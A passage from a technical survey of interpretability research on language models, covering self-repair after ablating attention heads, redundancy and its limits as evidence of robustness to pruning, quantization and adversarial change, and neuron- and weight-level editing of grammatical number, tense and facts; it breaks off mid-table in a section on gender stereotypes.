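In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran both parts of the test on GPT-2-small. Their prompts follow the pattern "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified eight backup attention heads and three main ones, which copy the missing name to the output. Gong and colleagues set the outputs of the three main heads to zero and measured the direct contributions to the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

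| | Intact model | Main heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin (includes other components) | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The main heads contributed 2.52 to the margin, but removing them reduced it by only 0.28. When Gong and colleagues also held the eight backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The change in the backups' outputs had therefore been compensating for some of the loss.

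The backups account for only about half of the change among the surviving heads. Their total rose by 1.11, while the total for the other 133 heads rose by 1.16. Those 133 include two heads known to reduce the model's preference for the right name, so much of their change may come from those two heads reducing it less.

Ablating the main and backup heads together lowered the margin by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from ablating the eleven heads one at a time. This shows that the heads can partly replace one another, but not how. Joint ablation removes both what the backups were already contributing and what they added in response to the loss of the main heads. To remove only the response, one can ablate the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs.

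### Removing the main heads first

In most models nobody knows which components are the backups. Gong and colleagues search for them by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already gone. The score for head u, given a set S of main heads, is

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S+u}) − E(z₀ − z_u)

where z₀ is the intact model's list of word scores and the subscripts show which heads are ablated. E measures the size of a change as its variance across words, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Subtracting the second term removes heads that were important all along.

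This ranking put a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by single ablations and 76% for ranking by the effect after the main heads were removed, without the subtraction. To check that the choice of main heads mattered, Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The figure then dropped to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

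The 94% overstates how well the method works, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. The top eight heads in its ranking included four of these backups. A much simpler ranking, based on whether the size of a head's output rises and falls with that of the main heads, reached 93% without any ablation. However, removing the simpler ranking's top eight heads along with the main ones reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the first ranking's top eight did.

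The evidence outside this task is weaker. Over 12 tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2-small, the score's rank correlation with how much each head contributed to the repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed heads involved in repeating earlier text, along with ten others. Choosing the ten with the highest scores did more damage than choosing ten at random in all eight models, but choosing heads by single ablation did even more damage in three of them, including Llama-3.1-8B.

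### Counterweights already at work

Ahmad and colleagues argue that an apparent response to damage is usually a fixed relation between components, which the ablation only reveals. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons (the core) accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

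Instead of deleting the core, they varied its signal. If a is a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner, they set it to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, with m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the statements, and at −1 it has its partner's activation. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron supported the right answer, by giving it the activation it had on the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. They fitted the results with a straight line:

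E(λ) = own + γλ

A neuron with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which supports the right answer more as the core supports it less. One such neuron, in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, had a contribution of −2.1 in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. At λ = −1, its contribution was +1.1, because the core was now pushing towards the wrong answer and the neuron still opposed it.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines for 81 later directions, most of them single MLP neurons. They had chosen these directions because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie". The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the results at ½ and −½, depending on the model.

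A backup that switched on only after the core failed would instead stay flat and then rise. The results are evidence against a sudden switch in most of these directions, although a gentle curve fitted the extra doses better than a straight line.

### Ablations outside the normal range

Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, so ordinary ablations can be placed on the same scale. For the earlier neuron, whose activation is 6 for plural nouns and 4 for singular ones, m is 5 and Δ is −2 when the noun is plural.

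| Replacement for a plural noun | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 0 |
| Value from a singular noun | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Zeroing this neuron sends later components a singular signal five times as strong as any real noun produces. A later component that counteracts this signal will respond more strongly as a result, which can look like a large repair even though no ordinary sentence would trigger a response of that size.

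Mean ablation is safer but not always neutral. When a neuron's activations on two paired prompts are nearly equal, Δ is small, so even a modest shift is a large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. For one of GPT-2-small's main name heads, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs; for another head, it did so on only 8%. A fixed slope can therefore produce very different amounts of apparent repair on different prompts.

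Gong and colleagues used zero ablation by default, so the sizes in their table are open to this objection. Their ranking of the backups is less open to it, because the ranking worked slightly better when they used averages, resampled values or random values of normal size instead of zeros.

### Where the two accounts agree and conflict

Both papers find a gradual response. When Gong and colleagues weakened the three main heads in steps of a quarter, the average extra loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This is almost exactly the straight line that Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but because these are averages over eight heads, individual heads could still be switching on at different points.

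Neither paper finds that normalization explains most of the response. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization scales fixed, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% of the response to normalization in the neurons they checked, but they swapped signals instead of deleting them. They acknowledge that a deletion shrinks the running total more than a swap does, so their figure doesn't apply to ordinary ablations.

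They also applied their method to GPT-2-small, swapping the signals of two of the three main name heads. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for head 7 in layer 10, one of the two heads that lower the right name's score. The next was −0.13, for a backup. This supports the suspicion that counterweights, and not only backups, produced the repair in Gong and colleagues' table.

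Part of the conflict is over how to describe the backup heads. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the main heads fail, but the eight backups together contributed +0.57 in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call the same heads counterweights whose opposition the ablation releases. But their definition requires only a negative slope, and a head with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. As a group, the backups are better described as helping a little in the intact model and more as the main heads weaken.

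The papers report conflicting results for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when they removed the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012 with a standard error of 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. Gong and colleagues removed one more main head than Ahmad and colleagues did, but this can't explain the difference, because that head is also in layer 10 and can't affect head 6.

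The replacement may explain the difference, because a swap still writes a name, though the wrong one, while zeroing writes none. A head that writes less whenever an earlier head has written any name would respond to zeroing but not to a swap. Alternatively, the result may depend on how one measures the slope, since all ten heads passed under a second version of Ahmad and colleagues' measurement.

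The weights can suggest candidate backups without any ablation. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if one knows only its activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights, which the proof doesn't cover. The better a later direction's input weights matched the core's output weights, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the weights didn't show whether the slope was positive or negative, so they can't identify which candidates are counterweights.

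Ahmad and colleagues accept that it would contradict their account if a component with no connection to the core in the intact model became active only after an ablation. Neither paper contains a clear example of this.

### MLP neurons and grammar

Most of the evidence for individual MLP neurons comes from Ahmad and colleagues. Of their 68 directions, 49 are individual MLP neurons, and 35 of those have negative slopes. These neurons affect judgements of truth, and Ahmad and colleagues selected them for vocabulary related to such judgements, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about MLP neurons in general. Gong and colleagues report running their method on groups of GPT-2-small's MLP neurons only to check that the software worked, and give no results.

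Neither 2026 paper tests part of speech, tense or grammatical number. The name task comes closest to grammar, but it requires the model to track which person the sentence has already mentioned twice, which is not a property of an individual word. Self-repair therefore remains a possible explanation for several results on grammar. For instance, Issam and colleagues attributed the damage from one ablation to the small number of later layers left to compensate, but did not measure whether those layers responded.

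Grammatical number would suit this test because "The key" and "The keys" supply the paired activations needed for the dose scale. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would also suit it, since they can partly replace one another. The layer-14 neuron might change its activation when a neuron in an earlier layer is removed. To check this, a researcher could remove the layer-5 neuron while holding the layer-14 neuron at its original activation. The prediction would survive if that activation was already enough, and fail if the layer-14 neuron had been compensating.

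## Judging what redundancy says about robustness

It is tempting to conclude from redundancy that a model is robust. But "robust" can mean at least four things:

- The model keeps working when some of its neurons are missing.
- It keeps working when its weights are slightly wrong, for instance because someone has rounded them to save memory.
- It keeps working on unusual inputs, such as dialect, verse or rare constructions.
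- It keeps working when someone deliberately changes its input, weights or activations to make it fail.

Most measurements of redundancy cover only the case where neurons are missing. Even in that case, a refitted probe can find a property in neurons that the model itself may not use for that property.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

How much spare copies help depends on whether they fail separately or together. The table gives the averaging probe's accuracy on the layer of noisy copies when the neurons are disturbed and the probe is not refitted.

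| Disturbance | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Separate extra noise in each neuron, variance 1 | 76.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| The same extra noise in every neuron, variance 1 | 76.0% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Every neuron shifted down by 1.5 | 65.1% | 57.9% | 50.0% |

With shared noise, 100 copies are about as accurate as a single undisturbed neuron. The shift is worse, because extra copies reduce accuracy. It lowers the typical activation for a plural noun from 1 to −0.5. A single noisy neuron is still above zero for 31% of plurals, but averaging 100 copies removes most of the noise without correcting the shift. The average is therefore almost never above zero, and the probe labels nearly every noun singular.

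Copies of a signal in a language model can fail together, because hundreds of output dimensions may get the plural signal from a single MLP unit. Later layers might still work without half of those dimensions, but if the unit doesn't respond to an unfamiliar noun, all of them lose the signal. Counting the copies in a layer's output therefore doesn't show how many independent sources they have.

### Spare neurons that the model doesn't read

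Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, gave an early example of a network that did not use the redundant copies of information in its input. They trained small networks to predict part of speech and other labels from 50-dimensional word2vec and GloVe word vectors. They then set one input dimension at a time to zero, without retraining, and measured how much the log probability of the correct label changed.

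For GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. The networks spread their reliance over most of the other dimensions only after both were removed. Accuracy did not fall. For part of speech, it was 91.2% with all the dimensions and 91.5% without dimension 31. Both dominant dimensions track how common a word is. The vectors evidently held enough other information for the tasks, even though the original networks relied on dimension 31.

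Li and colleagues applied dropout to networks that read already trained GloVe vectors, and it made the networks rely on the dimensions more evenly. The experiment therefore shows that dropout can make a network use copies of information already in the vectors, but not that dropout creates those copies. Sajjad and colleagues mistakenly describe the experiment as a comparison of GloVe vectors trained with and without dropout.

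Early evidence of spare capacity in transformers came from attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little, while Voita and colleagues trained a model to switch off heads it didn't need. Both found that most heads could be removed without catastrophic loss, although some seemingly minor heads proved critical.

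### Memorization, dropout and width

The best-known experiments on what makes a network tolerate missing units come from image classification. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly random ones. A network can learn a random label only by memorizing the image. They then set units to zero in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images.

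The networks that had to memorize lost accuracy sooner. This held for a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, though a larger share of random labels didn't always make accuracy fall faster. Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all the units at once in the two smaller networks and got the same result. They reason that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random loss is more likely to affect something the network needs.

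The relationship also appeared without random labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 models with varied training settings, tolerance and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914. The new images came from the same collection as the training images, so the correlation is little evidence of how networks handle unusual inputs.

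Morcos and colleagues also trained networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of missing units reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, networks trained on random labels declined much faster than those trained on correct labels. Their explanation is that a memorizing network makes only as many copies of a piece of information as it needs to survive the dropout it was trained with. If there are three copies, for example, all of them disappear only 0.8% of the time when a fifth of the units are removed at random, but 12.5% of the time when half are. A network that passes an ablation test may therefore still fail when more units are removed.

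Widening a layer can also produce copies of the same information. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* that when the last hidden layer of an image classifier was wide enough, its neurons tended to split into groups that carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. Above a critical width, the number of groups grew in proportion to the layer's width.

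The main experiment, described in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer of the widest network, a DenseNet40 trained on CIFAR10, and deleted the rest. Once the subset passed a critical size, the other neurons were largely redundant. Wider networks were more accurate because they averaged over more groups of neurons, much as the probe on the toy layer does. This averaging would not help if an unusual photograph disturbed every group in the same way.

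Doimo and colleagues found redundant neurons only in networks that had reached zero training error and been trained with regularization, which discourages overfitting. This doesn't contradict the results on memorization, because a network can fit every correct label by learning what cats and lorries look like, but it can't fit random labels that way.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to language models. The same words often have several possible continuations, so a model trained on a large collection of text can't reach zero error, and at least one of Doimo and colleagues' conditions is missing. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't essential. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) mentions work that traced memorization in transformers to particular neurons. That would fit with memorized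 text being more fragile than grammar, but locating those neurons doesn't show which of the two better survives random losses.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, often with 16 or fewer possible values for each. Redundancy gives some reason to expect a model to tolerate this. Suppose a later unit adds up 100 copies of a signal for grammatical number, and rounding changes each of its weights by a random 50% or so. The errors mostly cancel, so the total signal changes by only about 5%.

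Rounding errors don't always cancel, though. Suppose a scheme stores all of a layer's activations on one scale with 15 levels, from −7 to 7. If the activations lie between −3 and 3, the levels are 0.43 apart, and a copy with a value of 1 doesn't round to zero. If one unrelated neuron has an activation of 70, the levels have to be 10 apart, and every value between −5 and 5 rounds to zero. All 100 copies would then be lost. Quantization methods have various ways to avoid this, but the problem is real. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 that link unusually large features to difficulties with low precision.

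Good overall scores can also hide the damage. Gupta and colleagues cite Duan's finding that rounding Gemma-2-2B to seven bits degraded 18.7% of its active sparse-autoencoder features, while its overall score for predicting text improved.

Their own experiments measured how much damage reaches the output in models of different sizes. They used the missing-name task from the backup-head experiments and rounded the weights of the retrieval heads, which copy the right name, to four bits. They then compared the fall in these heads' direct contribution to the right name with the fall in the model's final preference for that name. The fall in preference was 55% of the fall in contribution in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B. In OPT, another family of models, this share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

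To find out why, Gupta and colleagues switched off enough retrieval heads in each Pythia model to remove a contribution of about 0.8, then measured how the other heads responded on 2,000 new prompts. In the table, "suppression" is the effect of later heads that lower the correct name's score. The final column shows how much the margin between the two names fell, with negative values meaning that it grew.

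| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

MLP blocks and normalization account for the rest. The three smaller models lost nothing overall, while the three larger ones lost more than half of what was removed.

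Gupta and colleagues emphasize suppression, which lowers the margin by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model and by 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to release. But judging from the table, this difference seems to explain only the 410M result. At 1B and 1.4B, suppression hardly changed and other heads did nearly all the repair. The sharp break between 1.4B and 2.8B comes from those other heads.

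The larger models still have heads that respond helpfully. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of these heads in the 12B model at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.30, although the net response of all the surviving heads had been only 0.07. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel in large models, but they haven't tested this.

The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its subtitle, *Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale*. The experiments compare the share of a given loss that reaches the output, not the total harm from compressing a whole model. A larger model could pass on more of each loss and still do better if rounding damaged its heads less. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, even rounding 170 retrieval heads removed a contribution smaller than the researchers' target of 0.5. The researchers also protected the suppressing heads from rounding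 and tested only one task.

The results show that a small model's tolerance of damage is poor evidence that a larger model will tolerate it. They also give reason not to infer spare copies from tolerance, because much of the small models' tolerance came from heads that changed their output after the damage.

### Unusual inputs and deliberate changes

Researchers usually measure redundancy on ordinary text, so the result shows that many neurons carry a property in that kind of text. An unfamiliar construction may disturb all of these neurons at once, as the shift did in the toy layer. Testing for this requires probing on the unusual text. If a probe fails there, the cause may be a change in activations that the redundant neurons share.

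A model can tolerate damage better on some inputs than on others. Gupta and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues (2019), who found that compressing neural networks did disproportionate harm on rare examples, and Marchisio and colleagues (2024), who found losses in languages with less training data. A model that loses neurons or numerical precision can therefore keep its average accuracy and still get worse on the inputs for which it had the least redundancy.

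Deliberate changes are even harder to withstand, because an attacker can push all the copies in the same wrong direction. Suppose that a random disturbance moves each of 100 copies up or down by 1. Most of these changes cancel, and the average moves by about 0.1. An attacker who moves every copy by 1 in the wrong direction changes each neuron by the same amount as the random disturbance, but moves the average by 1, which is enough to cancel the difference between singular and plural. With 10,000 copies, the chosen change is 100 times as effective as the random one. A layer's tolerance of random noise is therefore a worse guide to its tolerance of an attack when the layer has more copies.

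An attacker who controls only the text can't set each neuron freely. But all the copies of the information depend on that text, so a well-chosen edit may still change them all at once.

Research on batch normalization suggests that a training technique can improve one kind of tolerance while weakening the other. Batch normalization rescales a unit's activations during training, using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Morcos and colleagues found that it consistently made CIFAR10 networks more tolerant of missing units. Yet *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* reports earlier findings that it makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial (deliberately altered) inputs. These results come from separate studies, so the comparison is indirect.

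In contrast, Nanda and colleagues found more diffused redundancy in vision models trained on adversarial images. Such training may therefore increase redundancy, but that doesn't mean redundancy protects against attacks.

### Depending on a few parts

A model can withstand nearly every random ablation and still depend on a handful of neurons, because random ablations rarely hit them. Suppose that three units in an MLP block are indispensable. Ablating a random 1% of the block's units would spare all three 97% of the time. Five such tests would all show no damage 86% of the time, and the block would look redundant.

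Small-scale real examples include the six "an" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and the layer-23 neuron in their name-copying group. These neurons matter for particular predictions, but removing them wouldn't necessarily ruin the model's output in general. Gupta and colleagues cite a similar example from 2025, in which Wang and colleagues traced losses in factual recall after quantization to particular neurons and layers. They also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who use such dependence by keeping the weights that matter for a task at higher precision and rounding the rest.

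Gupta and colleagues' pruning experiment shows how to look for bad cases. They removed half of the eligible attention heads at random, but also searched up to 200,000 random selections for the three that removed the most of the top ten retrieval heads. A random half includes all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so a test with a few random selections would almost certainly miss that case. The model's average repair shrank as model size increased with these selections, but showed no steady trend with typical ones. They suggest that compression could damage one ability far more than others if it happened to affect the heads that ability depends on, though they haven't shown this for ordinary compression methods.

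Critical units aren't necessarily the most selective ones. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity by how much more active it was for its most activating class of image than for the others. In the digit network, this score had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from ablating the unit. In the CIFAR10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Ranking neurons by how clearly they mark plural nouns may likewise miss the ones that verb agreement depends on.

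A search for critical neurons should therefore rank neurons by their estimated effect on the output and test the top candidates both singly and in groups, since backup neurons can compensate for the loss of any one of them. Random groups are a useful control, but the worst result from the targeted search is a better guide to which neurons the model needs.

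## Editing a property that many neurons carry

An edit changes a model's activations or weights to alter one property of its output and leave everything else the same. Redundancy makes this harder. Suppose a model classifies nouns as singular or plural by averaging the 100 noisy copies in the earlier toy layer, and an editor wants it to classify plural nouns as singular. Each copy has a mean of 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, a gap of 2. The table shows the share of plural nouns that the model classifies as singular after three kinds of edit.

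| Copies edited | Set to zero | Moved down by the gap | Moved down by eight times the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 60 | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Zeroing removes evidence for "plural" without adding any for "singular", so it has almost no effect until nearly every copy is zeroed. Moving a few copies to their singular average fails because the remaining copies outweigh them. The exaggerated move works with only ten copies, but it pushes each one to about −15, a value no ordinary noun produces, which could disrupt anything else those neurons carry. A probe can still read the noun's actual grammatical number almost perfectly from the other 90 copies.

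### Tense, number and gender in translation

Some of the first edits of grammar through single neurons were in machine translation. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, worked with recurrent networks that translated English into other languages. They edited the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, which has 500 neurons:

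1. For each neuron, fit a simple classifier that predicts a property of the translated word, such as its tense, from the neuron's activation on the matching English word.
2. Take the best k neurons and set each of them, on the words to be changed, to μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂). Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current value of the property and μ₂ its average for the desired one. A β of −1 gives the desired value's average, and a more negative β overshoots it.
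3. Translate the sentence and count a success if the matching word now has the desired value.

| Change, English to Spanish | Neurons edited | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Even when the tense edits failed to produce the new tense, they usually removed the old one, though some of these cases may be errors in matching words between the two languages. In the past-to-present test, only 7% of the words still matched a past-tense word alone, while 25% matched no tensed word at all. In the other direction, the figures were 8% and 42%. The edits lowered translation quality by about 2 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. Zeroing the 50 neurons that Bau and colleagues ranked as most important lowered it by 15 to 20 points.

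They conjecture that number and gender are harder to change because more neurons carry them, but editing more than five neurons didn't help with gender. Another possible explanation is Spanish grammar. Most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model can change the gender only by choosing a different noun. In one example, "las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) became "los partidos", a masculine word that usually means political parties. Strong edits could also destroy the meaning. As they pushed a number neuron further, the translation of the same phrase changed from the correct singular "la parte interesada" to "gran útil" (roughly "great useful").

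### Moving neurons instead of zeroing them

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing neurons with moving their values in multilingual BERT. They edited layers 2, 7 and 12 on English, Spanish and French sentences, at every word that had the property. BERT could see all the words, so without an edit it would normally repeat them. A successful edit makes BERT produce the same word with a different value of the property, such as "slept" for "sleeps".

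Zeroing neurons rarely changed the property. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change BERT's output. Zeroing more made BERT predict mostly common words such as "and", and zeroing 600 to 700 made it predict meaningless punctuation. Sometimes zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons changed the property more often than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

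The second method moves each chosen neuron j towards the desired value:

hⱼ → hⱼ + αⱼ[qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z)]

where q(z) and q(z′) are the average activations for the old and new values. The multiplier αⱼ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one in the set. When they moved 50 neurons in layer 2 to change Spanish gender, 37% of predictions became the right word with the other gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons gave 0%.

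The move changed 49% of predictions in total, so about a quarter of the changes were unintended side effects. A multiplier of 8 is also a very large step. It takes a typical activation to −15 on the dose scale described earlier, where 1 is normal and −1 is the partner's value.

The table gives the share of successful changes and the number of neurons edited at the point where editing more brought little further gain.

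| Property and layer | Class means | Linear-probe weights | Greedy Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 38%, 30 neurons | 39%, 60 | 26%, 150 |
| English tense, layer 7 | 34%, 30 | 37%, 50 | 34%, 70 |
| English tense, layer 12 | 46%, 30 | 51%, 60 | 41%, 120 |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 35%, 60 | 28%, 110 | 19%, 100 |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 25%, 30 | 26%, 50 | 20%, 40 |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 40%, 80 | 23%, 150 | 16%, 140 |
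| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 37%, 50 | 29%, 50 | 25%, 80 |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 33%, 30 | 29%, 50 | 31%, 50 |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 35%, 60 | 26%, 130 | 16%, 110 |

Greedy Gaussian selection had found the most predictive small sets of neurons for probing, but it never had the highest success rate for editing. Class means had been the weakest of the three rankings for probing, yet they had the highest success rate in five of these nine editing cases and never needed more neurons than the others. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that ranking by class means tends to select neurons that the model uses.

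Redundancy may also help explain why edits work better on neurons chosen by class means than on those chosen by greedy selection. Ranking by class means gives near-duplicate neurons similar ranks, so an edit changes more of them and leaves fewer unchanged to counteract it. The comparison also favours class means by construction, because the edit moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and class means pick the neurons with the largest differences.

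### Knowledge neurons and agreement

Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two to five MLP units, which they called knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on grammar, where right and wrong answers are easier to define. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to BERT, using phrases such as "those horses".

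The method scores an MLP unit by

w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

where w is the unit's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct word as a function of that activation, and P′ is its derivative. The integral simplifies to P(w) − P(0), the effect of zeroing that unit alone. A unit whose work another unit can take over therefore gets a score near zero, as in the single ablations of the "an" group in Llama.

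The method also determines the size of the set. Niu and colleagues kept units that scored at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold until two to five units remained. Finding only a few neurons this way is therefore not evidence that other neurons lack the information.

The neurons it found were nonetheless consistent across nouns. One unit in layer 9, counting from 0, appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Another in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Zeroing the plural unit made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely, although the search had used only the four demonstratives.

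These shifts rarely changed BERT's choice. On four sets of agreement sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 points and stayed above 94%. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the rest of the model makes the final decision. This is what we would expect if many neurons carry grammatical number. However, Niu and colleagues only removed a signal. Pushing the two units towards the opposite number might have changed more predictions, as it did in multilingual BERT.

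They also doubt that the plural unit represents grammatical number. Zeroing it lowered the probability of "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. They argue that MLP units store patterns of which words occur together, and that storing them isn't knowledge of a fact or a rule. The result for "scattered" supports the claim about word patterns for this unit. Ablation can't settle whether such patterns count as knowledge, because that depends on how one defines knowledge.

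Changing weights gave stronger but narrower results. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), by Meng and colleagues (2022), changes one weight matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer for a given subject. Niu and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 XL follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edit changed the verb for one subject but did not change the agreement rule. The edited model also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but still wrote "The pilots near the dancers are".

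Factual edits had similar limits. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer at least 96% of the time on three sets of facts, but it did much worse on synonyms and reversed statements. After an edit made the model direct people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still directed people with "tooth pain" to a dentist.

### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit it

ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, a method for locating information in a running model. The method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. The layers where this brings back the right answer are presumed to hold the fact.

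Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing helps with editing. For 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they compared a layer's tracing score with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on facts with higher tracing scores (a correlation of −0.13).

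These percentages need careful interpretation because average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the task was to force the right answer from a noisy prompt, which closely resembles causal tracing.

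Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. A strong enough edit in one layer can then override what other layers have written. This differs from the redundancy that probes measure, because editing a layer can work well even if that layer never held the original answer.

Attention heads give a similar result. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best possible edits to heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness, and to 16 random heads. Editing the random heads often steered the model just as well. The truthfulness heads had looked much better than random ones under a simpler edit, so a comparison with random components is fair only if the edits to both are equally well optimized.

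Later work shows that tracing scores sometimes predict where edits succeed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words. In one of them, LLaDA, edits worked better in layers with higher tracing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, and edits also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the 0.98 doesn't contradict their result.

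Localization methods can also disagree. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports that causal tracing and a gradient-based alternative both pointed to later MLP blocks in Gemma-7B and missed the blocks that the paper identifies as looking up facts.

### Neurons shared by stereotypes and facts

Editing more neurons can overcome redundancy, but it also changes more neurons that have other functions. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) measured this for gender in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. It distinguishes factual gender, as in "woman" and "she", from stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is female. Several earlier studies had tried to reduce bias by zeroing the neurons behind stereotyped predictions.

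Veloso and Schütze zeroed the 10 or 50 MLP units that contributed most to such predictions. The table shows how Llama then divided its probability among the expected gender, the other gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Units zeroed | Stereotype prompts: expected / other / neutral | Factual prompts: expected / other / neutral |
|---|---|---|
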